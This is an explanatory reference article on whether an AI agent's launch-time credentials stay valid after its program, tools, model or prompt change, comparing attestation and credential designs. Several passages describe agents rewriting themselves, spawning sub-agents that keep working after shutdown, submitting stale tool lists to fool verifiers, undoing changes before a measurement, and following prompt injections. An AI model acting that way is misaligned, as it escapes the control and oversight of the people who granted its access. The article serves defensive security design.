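# Whether an AI agent's launch-time permissions stay valid when its components change

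## How an agent is given permissions at launch and what can change afterwards

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A coding agent, for instance, may read and edit a project's files, run the tests and push the result to a repository that a team shares. An agent needs permissions to use other people's systems, and it usually receives them once, when it starts. Whoever grants them relies on the program, model and tools that make up the agent at that moment. All of these can change while the agent runs, and the permissions often stay the same. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, lists this as the weakness of ordinary delegated credentials: the grant fixes their scope, and a capability the agent acquires later never triggers a new authorization.

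### What an agent consists of

The model cannot act on its own. A program called the harness sends the model its input, reads the action the model has chosen, calls the matching tool and returns the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. The harness also applies the permission rules. The operator describes the job in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The tools may be functions inside the harness or services elsewhere on the network. Many agents find and call these services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent may also include configuration files, stored memory and other agents that it starts. Each of these replaceable parts is a component.

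In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat the model and the harness together as what a user authorizes. They argue that monitoring only the model would miss changes to the components that select actions, fill in their details and execute them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent can do depends on its tool registry as well as the model's weights, so adding a deployment tool to the same model makes it a different agent for security purposes.

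### From start-up to credential

At launch, the operating system loads the harness's program file and creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and process ID. Running the same calculator program twice, for example, creates two processes from one file. The harness then reads its configuration and system prompt, connects to a model and registers its tools.

Next, something outside the agent has to establish what has just started. One mature way to do this is with SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, and SPIRE, the program that implements it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how this works. A SPIRE service runs on each machine. When a process asks for an identity, SPIRE looks up facts about it, such as the user account it runs under and the digest of the container image (the packaged software) it came from.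 SPIRE compares these with values that an administrator registered beforehand, and issues a short-lived certificate or token only if they match. A rogue process therefore cannot get the credential of another process on the same machine just by asking for it.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. Renaming one variable in a file completely changes the file's digest. Comparing digests therefore reveals that a file has changed, but as *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) observes, it can't distinguish a harmless tidying of the code from an injection of hostile instructions. Systems nonetheless use digests to tie an identity to content. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates under which an agent keeps its access only while the digest of its current manifest, the list of its skills, matches the digest in the certificate.

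SPIRE's check is a local form of attestation, which is signed evidence from a trusted measurer about which software is loaded or running. Remote attestation works between machines. For example, a hospital's server could withhold a decryption key until a security chip in the requesting machine has signed a record of the software that machine booted.

Once identified, the agent receives a grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organization's limits. It distinguishes a grant from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms one sensitive operation or expands the grant. The grant may already exist as a rule that an administrator wrote for the identity. Finally, the agent receives a credential, which is a token, key or certificate that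 it presents to show that it holds the identity or the grant. Such credentials often come from OAuth, the standard many web services use to issue access tokens.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. When an agent asks to delete a branch, a server may authenticate it and still refuse, because nobody gave it permission to delete. The identity that SPIRE certifies is used for authentication, and the scope in an OAuth token is used for authorization. A server that accepts a token often treats both identity and permissions as settled, although the token contains only what somebody concluded earlier. Otsuka and colleagues note that a token may stay valid long after the conditions that justified it have changed, and that the services accepting it typically have no direct channel back to the issuer.

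Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit human users' credentials. Agents in the last two groups have no launch-time identity of their own that a later change could depart from.

### An invented example

This reference uses one invented example throughout. At 09:00 a maintainer launches a coding agent with one program file, one model, one system prompt and three tools: a file search, a test runner and a client for the repository. The maintainer grants it permission to read one repository, push changes to one branch and spend 100 units on paid services. The agent's credential lasts 60 minutes. Four things happen during that hour.

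| Time | Event | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The agent's process runs another program | The program in execution | The process ID and the credential |
| 09:20 | The agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent for part of the task | The number of actors | The credential, if the sub-agent receives a copy |
| 09:35 | The supplier of the test runner changes it | The code behind the tool | The tool's name and the credential |
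| 09:50 | The agent updates itself | The program file and the system prompt | The agent's name and the credential |

At 09:55 a push to the permitted branch reaches the repository server, with a genuine credential that has five minutes left. If the server checks only the credential and the branch, it accepts the push, just as it would have at 09:01, when the agent was still exactly what the maintainer had launched.

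The first two events, re-execution and spawning, are routine on every Linux system. In re-execution, a running process replaces its program with another but remains the same process to the operating system. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) states that "there is no new process". The process ID stays the same, and files that the old program had opened stay open by default. For example, a start-up script may prepare some settings and then hand its own process over to a web server. Spawning adds a process. Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* describes a call that duplicates the calling process and gives the copy its own process ID. A command-line shell does this when a user types the name of a program, so the shell keeps running alongside the program.

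Events three and four need no special operation. They happen when a supplier publishes new code or the agent writes to a file that its harness will load.

### The condition for a grant to stay valid

What the repository server in the example lacks is a test that one can state in a sentence:

A permission granted to one identity justifies a later action only if the actor still has that identity or is a successor that the grantor has accepted.

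"Only if" makes this condition necessary but not sufficient. The action must also fall within the grant's scope, and the grant must not have expired or been revoked. Zhou and Zhang add that another agent must not have already used up what the task allowed. For example, if two purchasing agents each have permission to buy one item, they can buy two items for a task that allowed only one, even though each agent stays within its own limit.

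The condition resembles an older software weakness called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU, which MITRE lists as *CWE-367* in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The definition, reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *CWE-367*, covers a program that checks a resource before using it, although the resource can change in between and invalidate the check. Suppose a backup program confirms that a file is harmless and then opens it by name. If someone swaps the file in the meantime, the program opens a file it never checked. Zhang and Zhang call the agent problem a temporal relative of TOCTOU, except that the change is in the party holding the permission or the circumstances in which it acts, and the protected resource may stay the same.

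Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "still I". *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) shows why a name is not enough: if an agent's directory is copied to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. A digest of the content is a stricter test, but it can match when the authorization has changed. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) observe that an operator can install identical software twice, under separate authorizations, or restore it after its authority has been revoked. The digest may also change when a rebuild leaves the software's behaviour the same and the grantor would want to keep the agent. Comparing lists of tools is unreliable too because, as Zhang and Zhang note, an unchanged wrapper may call a different implementation on a remote server, as happens at 09:35 in the example.

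How easily a grant ends depends on which successors the grantor accepts. If the grantor accepts none, any changed byte ends the grant, so even harmless updates interrupt the agent. Accepting all of them keeps the grant valid for the whole session, whatever changes. Zhang and Zhang propose something between these extremes. Their grant contains a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change it may survive, and a fixed ceiling on the effects the agent may ever produce under it. If a change falls outside the envelope, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. In the example, the maintainer might have listed "new version of the test runner from the same supplier" and left out "new system prompt". The grant would then survive the change at 09:35 and lapse at 09:50. The proposal is formal, and Zhang and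 Zhang say they have not measured how often grants drift in this way or how much overhead the checking would add.

The grantor must be the one to accept a successor. An agent that could approve its own successor could extend its grant indefinitely, and passing tests adds little assurance when the agent can run, choose or rewrite them. The grantor must also accept the number of successors. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent with 100 units to spend that produces two modified versions of itself. Each version passes inspection on its own, but if each inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200.

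The condition does not cover a change in the phase of the task. When an agent moves from editing and testing code to pushing it, the stakes of its next action rise even though its model, harness and tools stay the same. Zhang and Zhang therefore count the phase of the task among the things that can make a grant stale. That seems right for authorization as a whole, but the phase is a fact about the circumstances rather than the agent. A narrow scope can deal with much of this problem, which is why the maintainer in the example named one branch.

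### Why ordinary services met the problem less often

An ordinary web service also consists of a program, libraries and settings, and its engineers replace them often. They mostly do this at deployment, when they stop the old version and start the new one, and the new process goes through identification again. The service changes little between deployments, so the identity established at the start remains fairly accurate.

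Agents weaken this link in two ways. First, much of what an agent does is decided only while it runs. Zhou and Zhang contrast conventional distributed systems, where programmers fix in code which component calls which, with agents, which work out their sequence of calls as they go, from text that mixes instructions with whatever they have just read. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that the process numbers and service accounts used to identify an agent stay the same while its goal, model and skills change. Second, an agent may be able to alter itself, because it can often write files and run programs, and its own parts are files and programs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) considers an agent that loads a verified skill, a reusable bundle of instructions and code, and then rewrites it in place. The skill still counts as verified for the rest of the session, although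 the version that was verified no longer exists. Zhu and Wang consider agents that edit their own code, deploy a successor and later return to an earlier version.

Conventional programs can also change after launch, so the difference is one of degree. Re-execution has been part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems since 1988, and programs have long had plug-ins and automatic updates. Such changes used to be occasional, and an engineer was usually in charge of them, but they can now be a routine step in an agent's work.

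Standards bodies have only begun to address this. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper for a planned project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST is considering several standards for the project, including OAuth and SPIFFE. It asked the public whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or depend on the task, whether authorization policies can update when an agent gains new tools, and how agents differ from today's microservices. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

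### Who acts, and how well

The condition concerns who is acting, not whether an approved agent acts well. If none of the four events in the example had happened, but the agent had misread a failing test at 09:30 and pushed a change that broke the build, the maintainer could reasonably complain. However, the actor would still have been I, the approved agent, and the grant would have covered the push.

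Deliberate manipulation can have the same outcome. In a prompt injection, text that the agent reads, such as a comment in a source file, contains instructions, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the credentials remain valid throughout. The signature is correct and the model's digest matches, even though the agent is working for someone else. Attestation does not help either, because it shows which code is running, not why the model chose an action. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge a similar limit. They prove that changes to an agent cannot push its protected effects past the user's ceiling, provided a monitor outside the agent's control mediates every such effect and never underestimates it. The proof does not establish that an action serves the user's intent.

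The line between influencing an agent and changing its components is not perfectly sharp. A hostile comment that sways one answer changes no component, but if the agent saves the comment to its memory as a rule for future work, a component has changed and the condition applies from then on. The condition also applies to improvements. If the maintainer's agent had switched at 09:50 to a more careful model that nobody had approved, the 09:00 grant would not have justified its next push, even though that push might well have been better.

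## What the identity recorded at launch covers

An identity can reveal a later change only if the change alters a fact used to create that identity. If the maintainer's grant depends on a user account, the agent can replace every file it has and still count as the same actor. With a grant that depends on a digest of every file, even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment makes the agent count as a different actor. Several designs lie between these two, and they differ in how much of the agent they cover and who measures it.

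Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an AI agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its system prompt and tools, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. A server can't learn anything about the system prompt from a credential for one of those processes, and it can't use a digest of the model's weights to tell one process from another.

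### Process and account labels

The narrowest record is the process ID, which the operating system already keeps. It identifies one process on one machine for as long as that process runs. A process keeps its ID when it re-executes, so the ID doesn't show that the program changed at 09:10. A sub-agent that runs as a separate process gets a new ID, but the repository server can't look up process IDs on the maintainer's machine.

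An account label covers more processes and contains less information about each. In an example from SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a web application's identity has only one condition on the process itself, that it runs under Unix group ID 1000. Any program running under that group on the same machine can obtain the identity. If the maintainer registered the coding agent this way, a shell or compiler that the agent starts would qualify too, because child processes normally inherit their parent's account.

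### Workload identities from SPIRE

The web application's identity is a genuine SPIFFE identity, so the framework can be as loose as its administrator makes it. SPIRE calls the conditions that an administrator registers "selectors". According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a central server stores the selectors and signs the identities, and a service on each machine hands the identities out. SPIRE calls that service an "agent", but it contains no AI, so "node service" is a clearer name.

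*Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes two checks. The node service first proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document from the cloud provider or a security chip. When a process on that machine requests an identity, the node service queries the operating system or the container software about it. The process presents no password or key, which is safe only because the node service runs on the same machine and can look the process up.

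The selectors determine what the identity shows about the agent. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists user and group IDs, service accounts and container image IDs among them. An image's digest is a better selector than its name. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation for a commercial product, warns that a name can come to refer to a different image if someone publishes again under the same tag. But the digest covers only the image from which the container started, so it stays the same when the agent rewrites its own files inside the running container at 09:50.

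According to its documentation, SPIRE's Unix plug-in offers a stricter selector, a SHA-256 digest of the program binary, if the administrator switches it on. The documentation also warns that a malicious process with a very large binary could overload the node service with hashing. With this selector, a process that had re-executed into another program at 09:10 would fail its next check. But many AI agents are Python scripts. The binary in such a process is the Python interpreter, so its digest doesn't change however much of the script the agent rewrites.

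None of these facts reach the repository server. The certificate contains a name, so the server can't tell whether that name is based on a group ID or a digest. Segat mentions two draft standards that would attach hardware evidence to the identity, but no working group has adopted either.

### Digests of the program

A code digest identifies an agent by its program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a commitment, which works like a digest of the program and is stored in a public register on a blockchain. The agent then runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that one particular program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private inputs. If someone substitutes other code, the proof no longer matches the registered commitment. The method also compares the agent's local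 configuration with the registered version.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* objects that the program stays the same when an agent discovers a new tool through MCP. The objection seems right, since a harness is built to load tools its programmers never saw, and a digest of the harness covers the loading code but not the tools it loads. The same paper reports that one proof takes about 120 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model when it covers the model's whole computation.

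*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating-system layer beneath agents, uses an identity card that binds the code to the developer, the operator and the deployment context. In the example, only the code changes at 09:50. The operator is the maintainer for the whole hour, and that field is mainly useful for establishing afterwards who was responsible. The deployment context would change if somebody moved the agent from a test machine to a production server, where the same code can do far more damage. The developer field becomes inaccurate after a self-update, because it still names the people who wrote the original code although the agent has written part of what now runs. The card also sets a separate ceiling on what the agent may do. The paper presents a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, and lists no measurements among its contributions.

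### Certificates for the model, tools and permissions

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (March 2026) starts from what the agent can do. Its capability-bound certificate has ten fields and extends X.509, the certificate format web servers use.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The agent that holds the certificate |
| Parent identifier | The person, organization or agent that issued it |
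| Public key | The key for checking the agent's signatures |
| Model binding | Provider, model name and version |
| Skills manifest | For each tool, its identifier, version, hash and permissions |
| Trust constraints | Most sensitive credentials allowed, remaining levels of delegation, permitted models, maximum rate of calls |
| Reproducibility commitment | How closely a repeat run on the same input must match the original |
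| Start and end of validity | Two fields |
| Signature | The issuer's signature |

To compute the manifest hash, the issuer puts the tool entries into a fixed order and encoding, so that the same tools always give the same result, and applies SHA-256. Later the current tool list goes through the same steps. If H(cert) is the certified hash and H(t) is the hash at time t, the rule is:

Access at time t only if H(t) = H(cert).

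Adding a browser tool ends the agent's access until someone issues a new certificate, and so does changing a single byte in the source code of an open-source tool. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so it misses changes to the code behind it. The paper estimates that ten tools with weekly updates need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds of computing time. The paper also says a person or organization should reauthorize every change, and 520 reviews a year is a burden. To reduce it, the paper suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of tool versions, but both could let in versions that nobody has reviewed.

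When an agent requests access, the verifier goes through four phases:

1. It checks that the chain of certificates starts at a root it trusts, that every signature is valid, and that each certificate's limits are narrower than those of the certificate above it.
2. It hashes the current tool list and compares the result with the certified hash.
3. It checks that the requested credential isn't more sensitive than the certificate allows.
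4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

A failure in any phase blocks the request. Suppose the maintainer's agent had added a web browser from a plug-in marketplace at 09:40. Its next request would pass the first phase because all the signatures would still be valid, but it would fail the second. An ordinary OAuth server would have let the request through, since it doesn't check which tools the agent has.

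Verification in the basic version, which uses ordinary signatures, takes 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 computer. A typical MCP call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle. Nearly all of the verification time goes into checking signatures, at about 33 microseconds each. Hashing ten tools takes about 5 microseconds, so the capability check adds almost no time to verifying an ordinary certificate. But the verifier in this version has to see the complete tool list, and a company may not want to show a trading partner which tools its agents use.

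The enhanced version adds privacy by using BBS+, a signature scheme that lets the holder of a signed list reveal some entries and prove statements about the others. For example, an agent could prove that its model is one of several approved models without revealing which one. Creating the proof takes the agent 14.7 milliseconds, and verification takes another 13.8 milliseconds.

The paper also tests the scheme in a pipeline of five agents that make real calls to Claude models. The scheme caught all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 630 legitimate tool calls. In one attack, a tool's code changed while its name stayed the same, and the manifest hash revealed the change. In another, an agent with a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the check against the model field caught the mismatch. That check would miss an agent that names the certified model while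 running another one. Elsewhere, the paper lists model substitution as undetected unless someone reruns the certified model on the recorded input and compares the outputs.

### Why the hash leaves out conversation and memory

The manifest hash excludes the conversation and the agent's memory. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* argues that a tool description and a user's message are both text inside the model but have different functions outside it. The tools determine which actions are possible, and the conversation influences which of them the model chooses. Tools change occasionally, but the conversation changes with every message, so including it in the hash would end the agent's access after the first reply.

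The manifest hash works well for narrow tools. If an agent can only search files, no message can make it push code. The hash is less useful when a tool can run arbitrary programs. The paper concedes that for a shell, the hash records only that the agent has one, which isn't enough to predict what the agent will run. The maintainer's test runner looks narrow but has the same problem, because it executes whatever tests the agent has written. If the agent stores a script in its memory and later runs it as a "test", it has in effect gained a new tool without changing the manifest hash.

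The certificate also has no field for the system prompt or the harness's program file. Otsuka and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the configured agent, and name a hash of it as a typical identity record. Both could go into the manifest hash without ending access at every message, since neither normally changes during a session. So could rules that the agent has saved to memory for all its future tasks. Leaving out the conversation seems right, but the certificate also leaves out much material that changes slowly. The paper relies on a signed log for any text the hash omits, which lets an investigator trace poisoned text afterward but doesn't block it. Zhu and Wang propose a different manifest, with eight fields, for agents that modify themselves.

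### Attestation of the whole stack

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that measures both the agents and the software beneath them. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud company can't read or alter it.

Before the virtual machine launches, the processor measures a small program, the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform that will run the agents. Omega records the digest of each component as it loads, and the boot continues only if the digest matches a reference value in the monitor. The graphics processor that runs the model provides its own attestation report. Agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels, where the hardware prevents them from tampering with the monitor or its records.

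Repeating all of this for every request would be slow, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. A user checks the platform once, sending a random number that the signed report must include to show that it isn't a replay of an old report. On an application's first run, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuning weights and the agent's policy, and stores the results. After each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and combines these with the stored values in a new report.

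The stored values save time, but they can go out of date. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after Omega validates it, and they don't try to defend against a later compromise of that component. A report at 09:55 could therefore combine a fresh measurement of the request with a measurement of the agent from 09:00.

Attestation may also cover only part of an agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such hardware, points out that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of an agent, because the agent's memory services and tools may run elsewhere. Omega checks each call to an outside tool against a policy, but it can't measure the code on the supplier's machine.

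### Who takes the measurement

A matching digest proves little if the agent chose which data to hash. Segat summarizes the terms that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, uses for the parties involved. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares that evidence with reference values, and a relying party, such as the repository server in the example, acts on the result. Because attesters report on themselves, their evidence is useful only if the part being measured cannot tamper with the part that measures it.

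Agent cards fail this test. Agents use these documents to advertise their skills under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the cards are self-declared and that no third party confirms which model an agent uses or how it behaves. A publisher's signature can show that nobody has altered a card, but not that its contents are true.

Capability-bound certificates have a similar weakness. The issuer signs the certified hash, but the current hash is only as accurate as the tool list used to compute it, and the verification function simply takes that list as an input. The paper's threat model allows an attacker to control some of the agents. If such an agent had added a browser, it could submit its tool list from 09:00, and the hashes would match. In the BBS+ version, the agent computes the current hash itself, so its proof shows that it knows a list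 matching the certificate, not that those are the only tools it has loaded.

A monitor between the agent and its tools gives better evidence because it observes the calls directly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* includes a 520-line Python proxy of this kind and reports that it detected an injected tool and a replaced tool in under 165 microseconds each. But a proxy only observes what passes through it, so Zou and colleagues state that an agent in AgentKernel must have no other route to the same models, tools or data stores. In AgentKernel, a trusted program outside the agent, called the kernel, creates the agent's private key and identity card, and a central registry signs the card. The agent can request signatures but can't copy the key. The registry still depends on the kernel for an accurate record of the code.

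SPIRE's node service also runs outside the process it measures, but it relies on information from the operating system. An agent that gained administrator rights on the machine could falsify that information, a realistic risk for coding agents that run arbitrary commands. Omega's measurements are harder to falsify because they start in the processor. However, its users have to trust the hardware makers, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model. Lin and colleagues' method needs no trusted measurer because a false proof fails the mathematical check, but a proof that covers the model is far too slow for routine use.

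### Which of the four changes each identity reveals

A record from 09:00 can be used to detect a change in the agent only if someone measures the agent again and compares the results. We generously assume that someone does this right after each event and that the agent can't falsify the new measurement.

At 09:10 the running program changes, so a digest of the program reveals the change. The account and container image stay the same, and the capability-bound certificate doesn't reveal the change either, because the tool list is the same. At 09:20 the sub-agent has the same account as its parent, and perhaps the same program and tools. With a copy of the credential, it looks identical to its parent unless a system such as AgentKernel or Omega starts it and gives it a separate record. At 09:35 the new code is on the supplier's server, which none of the maintainer's measurements cover. At 09:50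 a program digest reveals the new program file, but it reveals the new system prompt only if the prompt was hashed too.

| Identity | 09:10 Another program runs | 09:20 Sub-agent starts | 09:35 Test runner changes | 09:50 Agent updates itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process ID | No | Yes, if it is a separate process | No | No |
| User account | No | No | No | No |
| SPIFFE identity with account and image digest | No | No | No | Only if the update arrives as a new image |
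| Digest of the program | Yes | Only if it runs a different program | No | Program file yes, prompt only if included |
| AgentKernel's identity card | Yes | Yes, if the kernel starts it | No | Program file yes, prompt only if included |
| Capability-bound certificate | No | No | Only if the verifier can hash the supplier's code | No |
| Omega's attestation | Only if the platform loads the program | Yes, if the platform starts it | No | Once the platform loads the new files |

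The capability-bound certificate does badly here partly because the example doesn't include a new tool, the change it was designed for. The certificate covers the model and the tools, which a program digest omits, but it doesn't cover the program, so a wider identity doesn't always contain the narrower ones. A maintainer who wanted to detect both a new tool and a rewritten harness would need both the certificate and the digest.

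The change at 09:35 is the hardest to detect, because the supplier's server would have to produce its own evidence, from a verifier that the maintainer accepts. Segat finds that current systems require each pair of parties to arrange this in advance, and that organizations which distrust each other have no shared way to agree on a verifier. This is a particular problem for agents that find their tools while they run, because nobody knows beforehand which suppliers they will use.

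## The interval between checking an identity and using it

A measurement of an agent describes one moment, but servers rely on it until the next measurement. If the maintainer's agent is measured at 09:00 and 10:00, the push at 09:55 relies on a measurement that is 55 minutes old.

Three things can go out of date between checking an agent's identity and relying on it. The agent may no longer be the one the maintainer approved. The outside world may have changed since the agent looked at it, for example because a colleague has pushed to the same branch. The agent may also no longer need a permission, because it has already fixed the bug the permission was for. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) traces stale permissions and stale readings of files and web pages to one design fault, authorization that is "checked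 once and trusted forever". These problems do share that fault, but they need different remedies, because measuring the agent's code every minute won't reveal a colleague's commit or a finished task.

### Changes undone before the next measurement

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest treatment of the first problem. It covers devices with a few kilobytes of memory, such as sensors that report electricity use. A verifier sends the device a random number, called a challenge. Protected code on the device then computes an authentication code from the challenge, a secret key and the contents of program memory. The verifier knows the key and the expected contents, so it can check the authentication code.

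A correct answer shows only that the right program was in memory when the device computed the answer. Somebody could run altered software for most of a billing period and restore the original before the check. Keeping the schedule of checks secret doesn't prevent this, because the altered software can detect the incoming request and erase itself before the device answers.

The paper defines security against such changes as a game:

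1. The verifier chooses a starting time, t₀.
2. The adversary gets full control of the device's software and may run the attestation function as often as it likes.
3. At a later time, t₁, the adversary receives a fresh challenge.
4. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts its answer for the expected program M, although program memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation does not meet this definition, because the adversary can change the program after t₀, restore M and then answer the challenge honestly.

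More frequent measurement shortens the gaps but can take up most of the processor's time. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues suppose that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and leave. Measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second on such a device. To catch the malware every time, the device must do less than a million cycles of useful work between measurements. That leaves less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.74%, of the processor's time for useful work. Some malware would need far fewer cycles, for instance to switch a single output on or off.

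RATA solves this with a small hardware module that monitors every write to program memory and stores the time of the latest one. The device includes this time in the memory it measures, and resets if software tries to overwrite it. The verifier now checks that the contents match M and that the latest change happened before t₀. Restoring the original program is also a write, so malware that does this to hide itself still updates the stored time.

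Many cheap devices have no reliable clock. For these, a second version of RATA stores a challenge instead of a time. After memory changes, the hardware saves the challenge from the next authenticated request and keeps it until memory changes again. The verifier knows when it sent each challenge, so it can tell from the saved one whether memory has changed since an earlier check. Both versions also make attestation faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed usually doesn't have to measure all of it again.

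An AI agent is harder to cover than these devices, where code can run only from program memory and one module can therefore detect every change of program. A comparable record for an agent would have to cover every component on which the grant depends, and the agent must not be able to edit it. With such a record, the maintainer could see at 10:00 that the agent had replaced its program file at 09:50, even if the agent had restored the old file at 09:58. But the record would not stop the push at 09:55 because, like RATA, it only detects changes.

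### How many calls an interval exposes

Without a record of changes, the length of the interval determines how much an altered agent can do. Suppose a verifier measures the agent every D minutes, and a lasting change comes at a random moment, u minutes after the last measurement. The change goes unnoticed for D − u minutes. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and D, the average is D/2 and the worst case is D. An agent that makes r calls a minute therefore makes r × D/2 calls on average before the next measurement. At 20 calls a minute, the numbers are:

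| Time between measurements | Measurements per hour | Calls exposed on average | Calls exposed at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 150 | 300 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 10 | 20 |

With hourly measurements, the program that started at 09:10 in the example would have 50 minutes, or 1,000 calls, before the next measurement. The self-update at 09:50 would have 10 minutes, or 200 calls.

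The averages describe accidental changes better than attacks, because an attacker who knows the schedule can make a change just after a measurement and get the full D minutes, or undo it before the next measurement and escape detection.

The table also applies only if the agent loses access as soon as a measurement fails. If the verifier measures every five minutes but a failure only blocks the next renewal, an agent with a 60-minute credential can keep using it for most of an hour. Either the credential must expire by the next measurement, or a failed measurement must revoke it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps agents' keys in secure hardware, revokes a credential when a repeated attestation fails.

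Short-lived credentials help reveal a change only if renewal includes a new measurement. Suppose the maintainer's agent had five-minute credentials, and the issuer renewed each one only because the previous one was still valid. After the change at 09:10, the agent would collect nine new credentials between 09:15 and 09:55, and none of the renewals would reveal the change. The short lifetime would still limit the use of a stolen copy. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would tie validity to conditions instead of time. The agent's key sits in hardware and stops working once the conditions fail.

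### Expiry, revocation and heartbeats

Once someone detects a change or decides to stop the agent, every server that accepts the agent's credential has to start refusing it. If the system relies only on expiry, nobody has to notify the servers, but they may keep accepting the credential until it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates.

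Revocation cancels a credential before it expires, but it works only if the server finds out. The server can download a list of cancelled credentials or ask the issuer about each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Decentralized systems therefore tend to use short-lived credentials, which suit long-running agents badly because they must be reissued repeatedly. *Agent Authenticator* avoids part of the problem by destroying the agent's keys when the organization's identity provider revokes a session. The agent then can't produce new signatures, even for a server that hasn't received notice of the revocation.

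Deochake's proposal reverses the default, so that access ends unless a parent agent keeps confirming it. He is concerned with sub-agents that go on working after an operator has shut down the agent that started them. The parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it authenticates. The server checks the signatures and the age of the heartbeat, for which it needs only the parent's public key and its own clock. If W is the greatest age it accepts, h the interval between heartbeats and ε the possible clock error, then a sub-agent loses access at most

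W + h + ε

after the parent stops. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and gives 40 seconds as the worst case, which implies that servers accept heartbeats about 30 seconds old. That is 90 times shorter than the life of a one-hour token.

| Method | Delay after the decision to stop | Running cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Up to 60 minutes | One renewal an hour | Works until it expires |
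| 5-minute certificate | Up to 5 minutes | 12 renewals an hour | Works until it expires |
| Revocation list | Until the server's next download | Regular downloads | The server has only an old list |
| Asking the issuer at every call | Until the next call | One extra request per call | The server must refuse the call or accept it unchecked |
| 10-second heartbeat | Up to 40 seconds | 16.8 bytes a second per sub-agent | Access ends soon after the last heartbeat arrives |

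Deochake's comparison lists a delay of 15 to 60 minutes for checking an OAuth token with its issuer. That figure seems to be the token's lifetime, which would be the delay for a server that can't reach the issuer. A server that checks with the issuer at every call learns of a revocation immediately, but each check requires a network request.

In Deochake's tests, a full authentication took 0.26 milliseconds, and heartbeats made tool calls take 0.71% longer for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. When he stopped the parent in a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, all of them lost access within the predicted time. But a server can't distinguish a stopped parent from a broken connection, so a network fault can lock out agents that should still have access. Deochake reports that buffers, grace periods and several delivery routes reduce these wrongful refusals to 0.01% even under extreme packet loss.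 However, a grace period also lets a stopped agent keep its access for longer.

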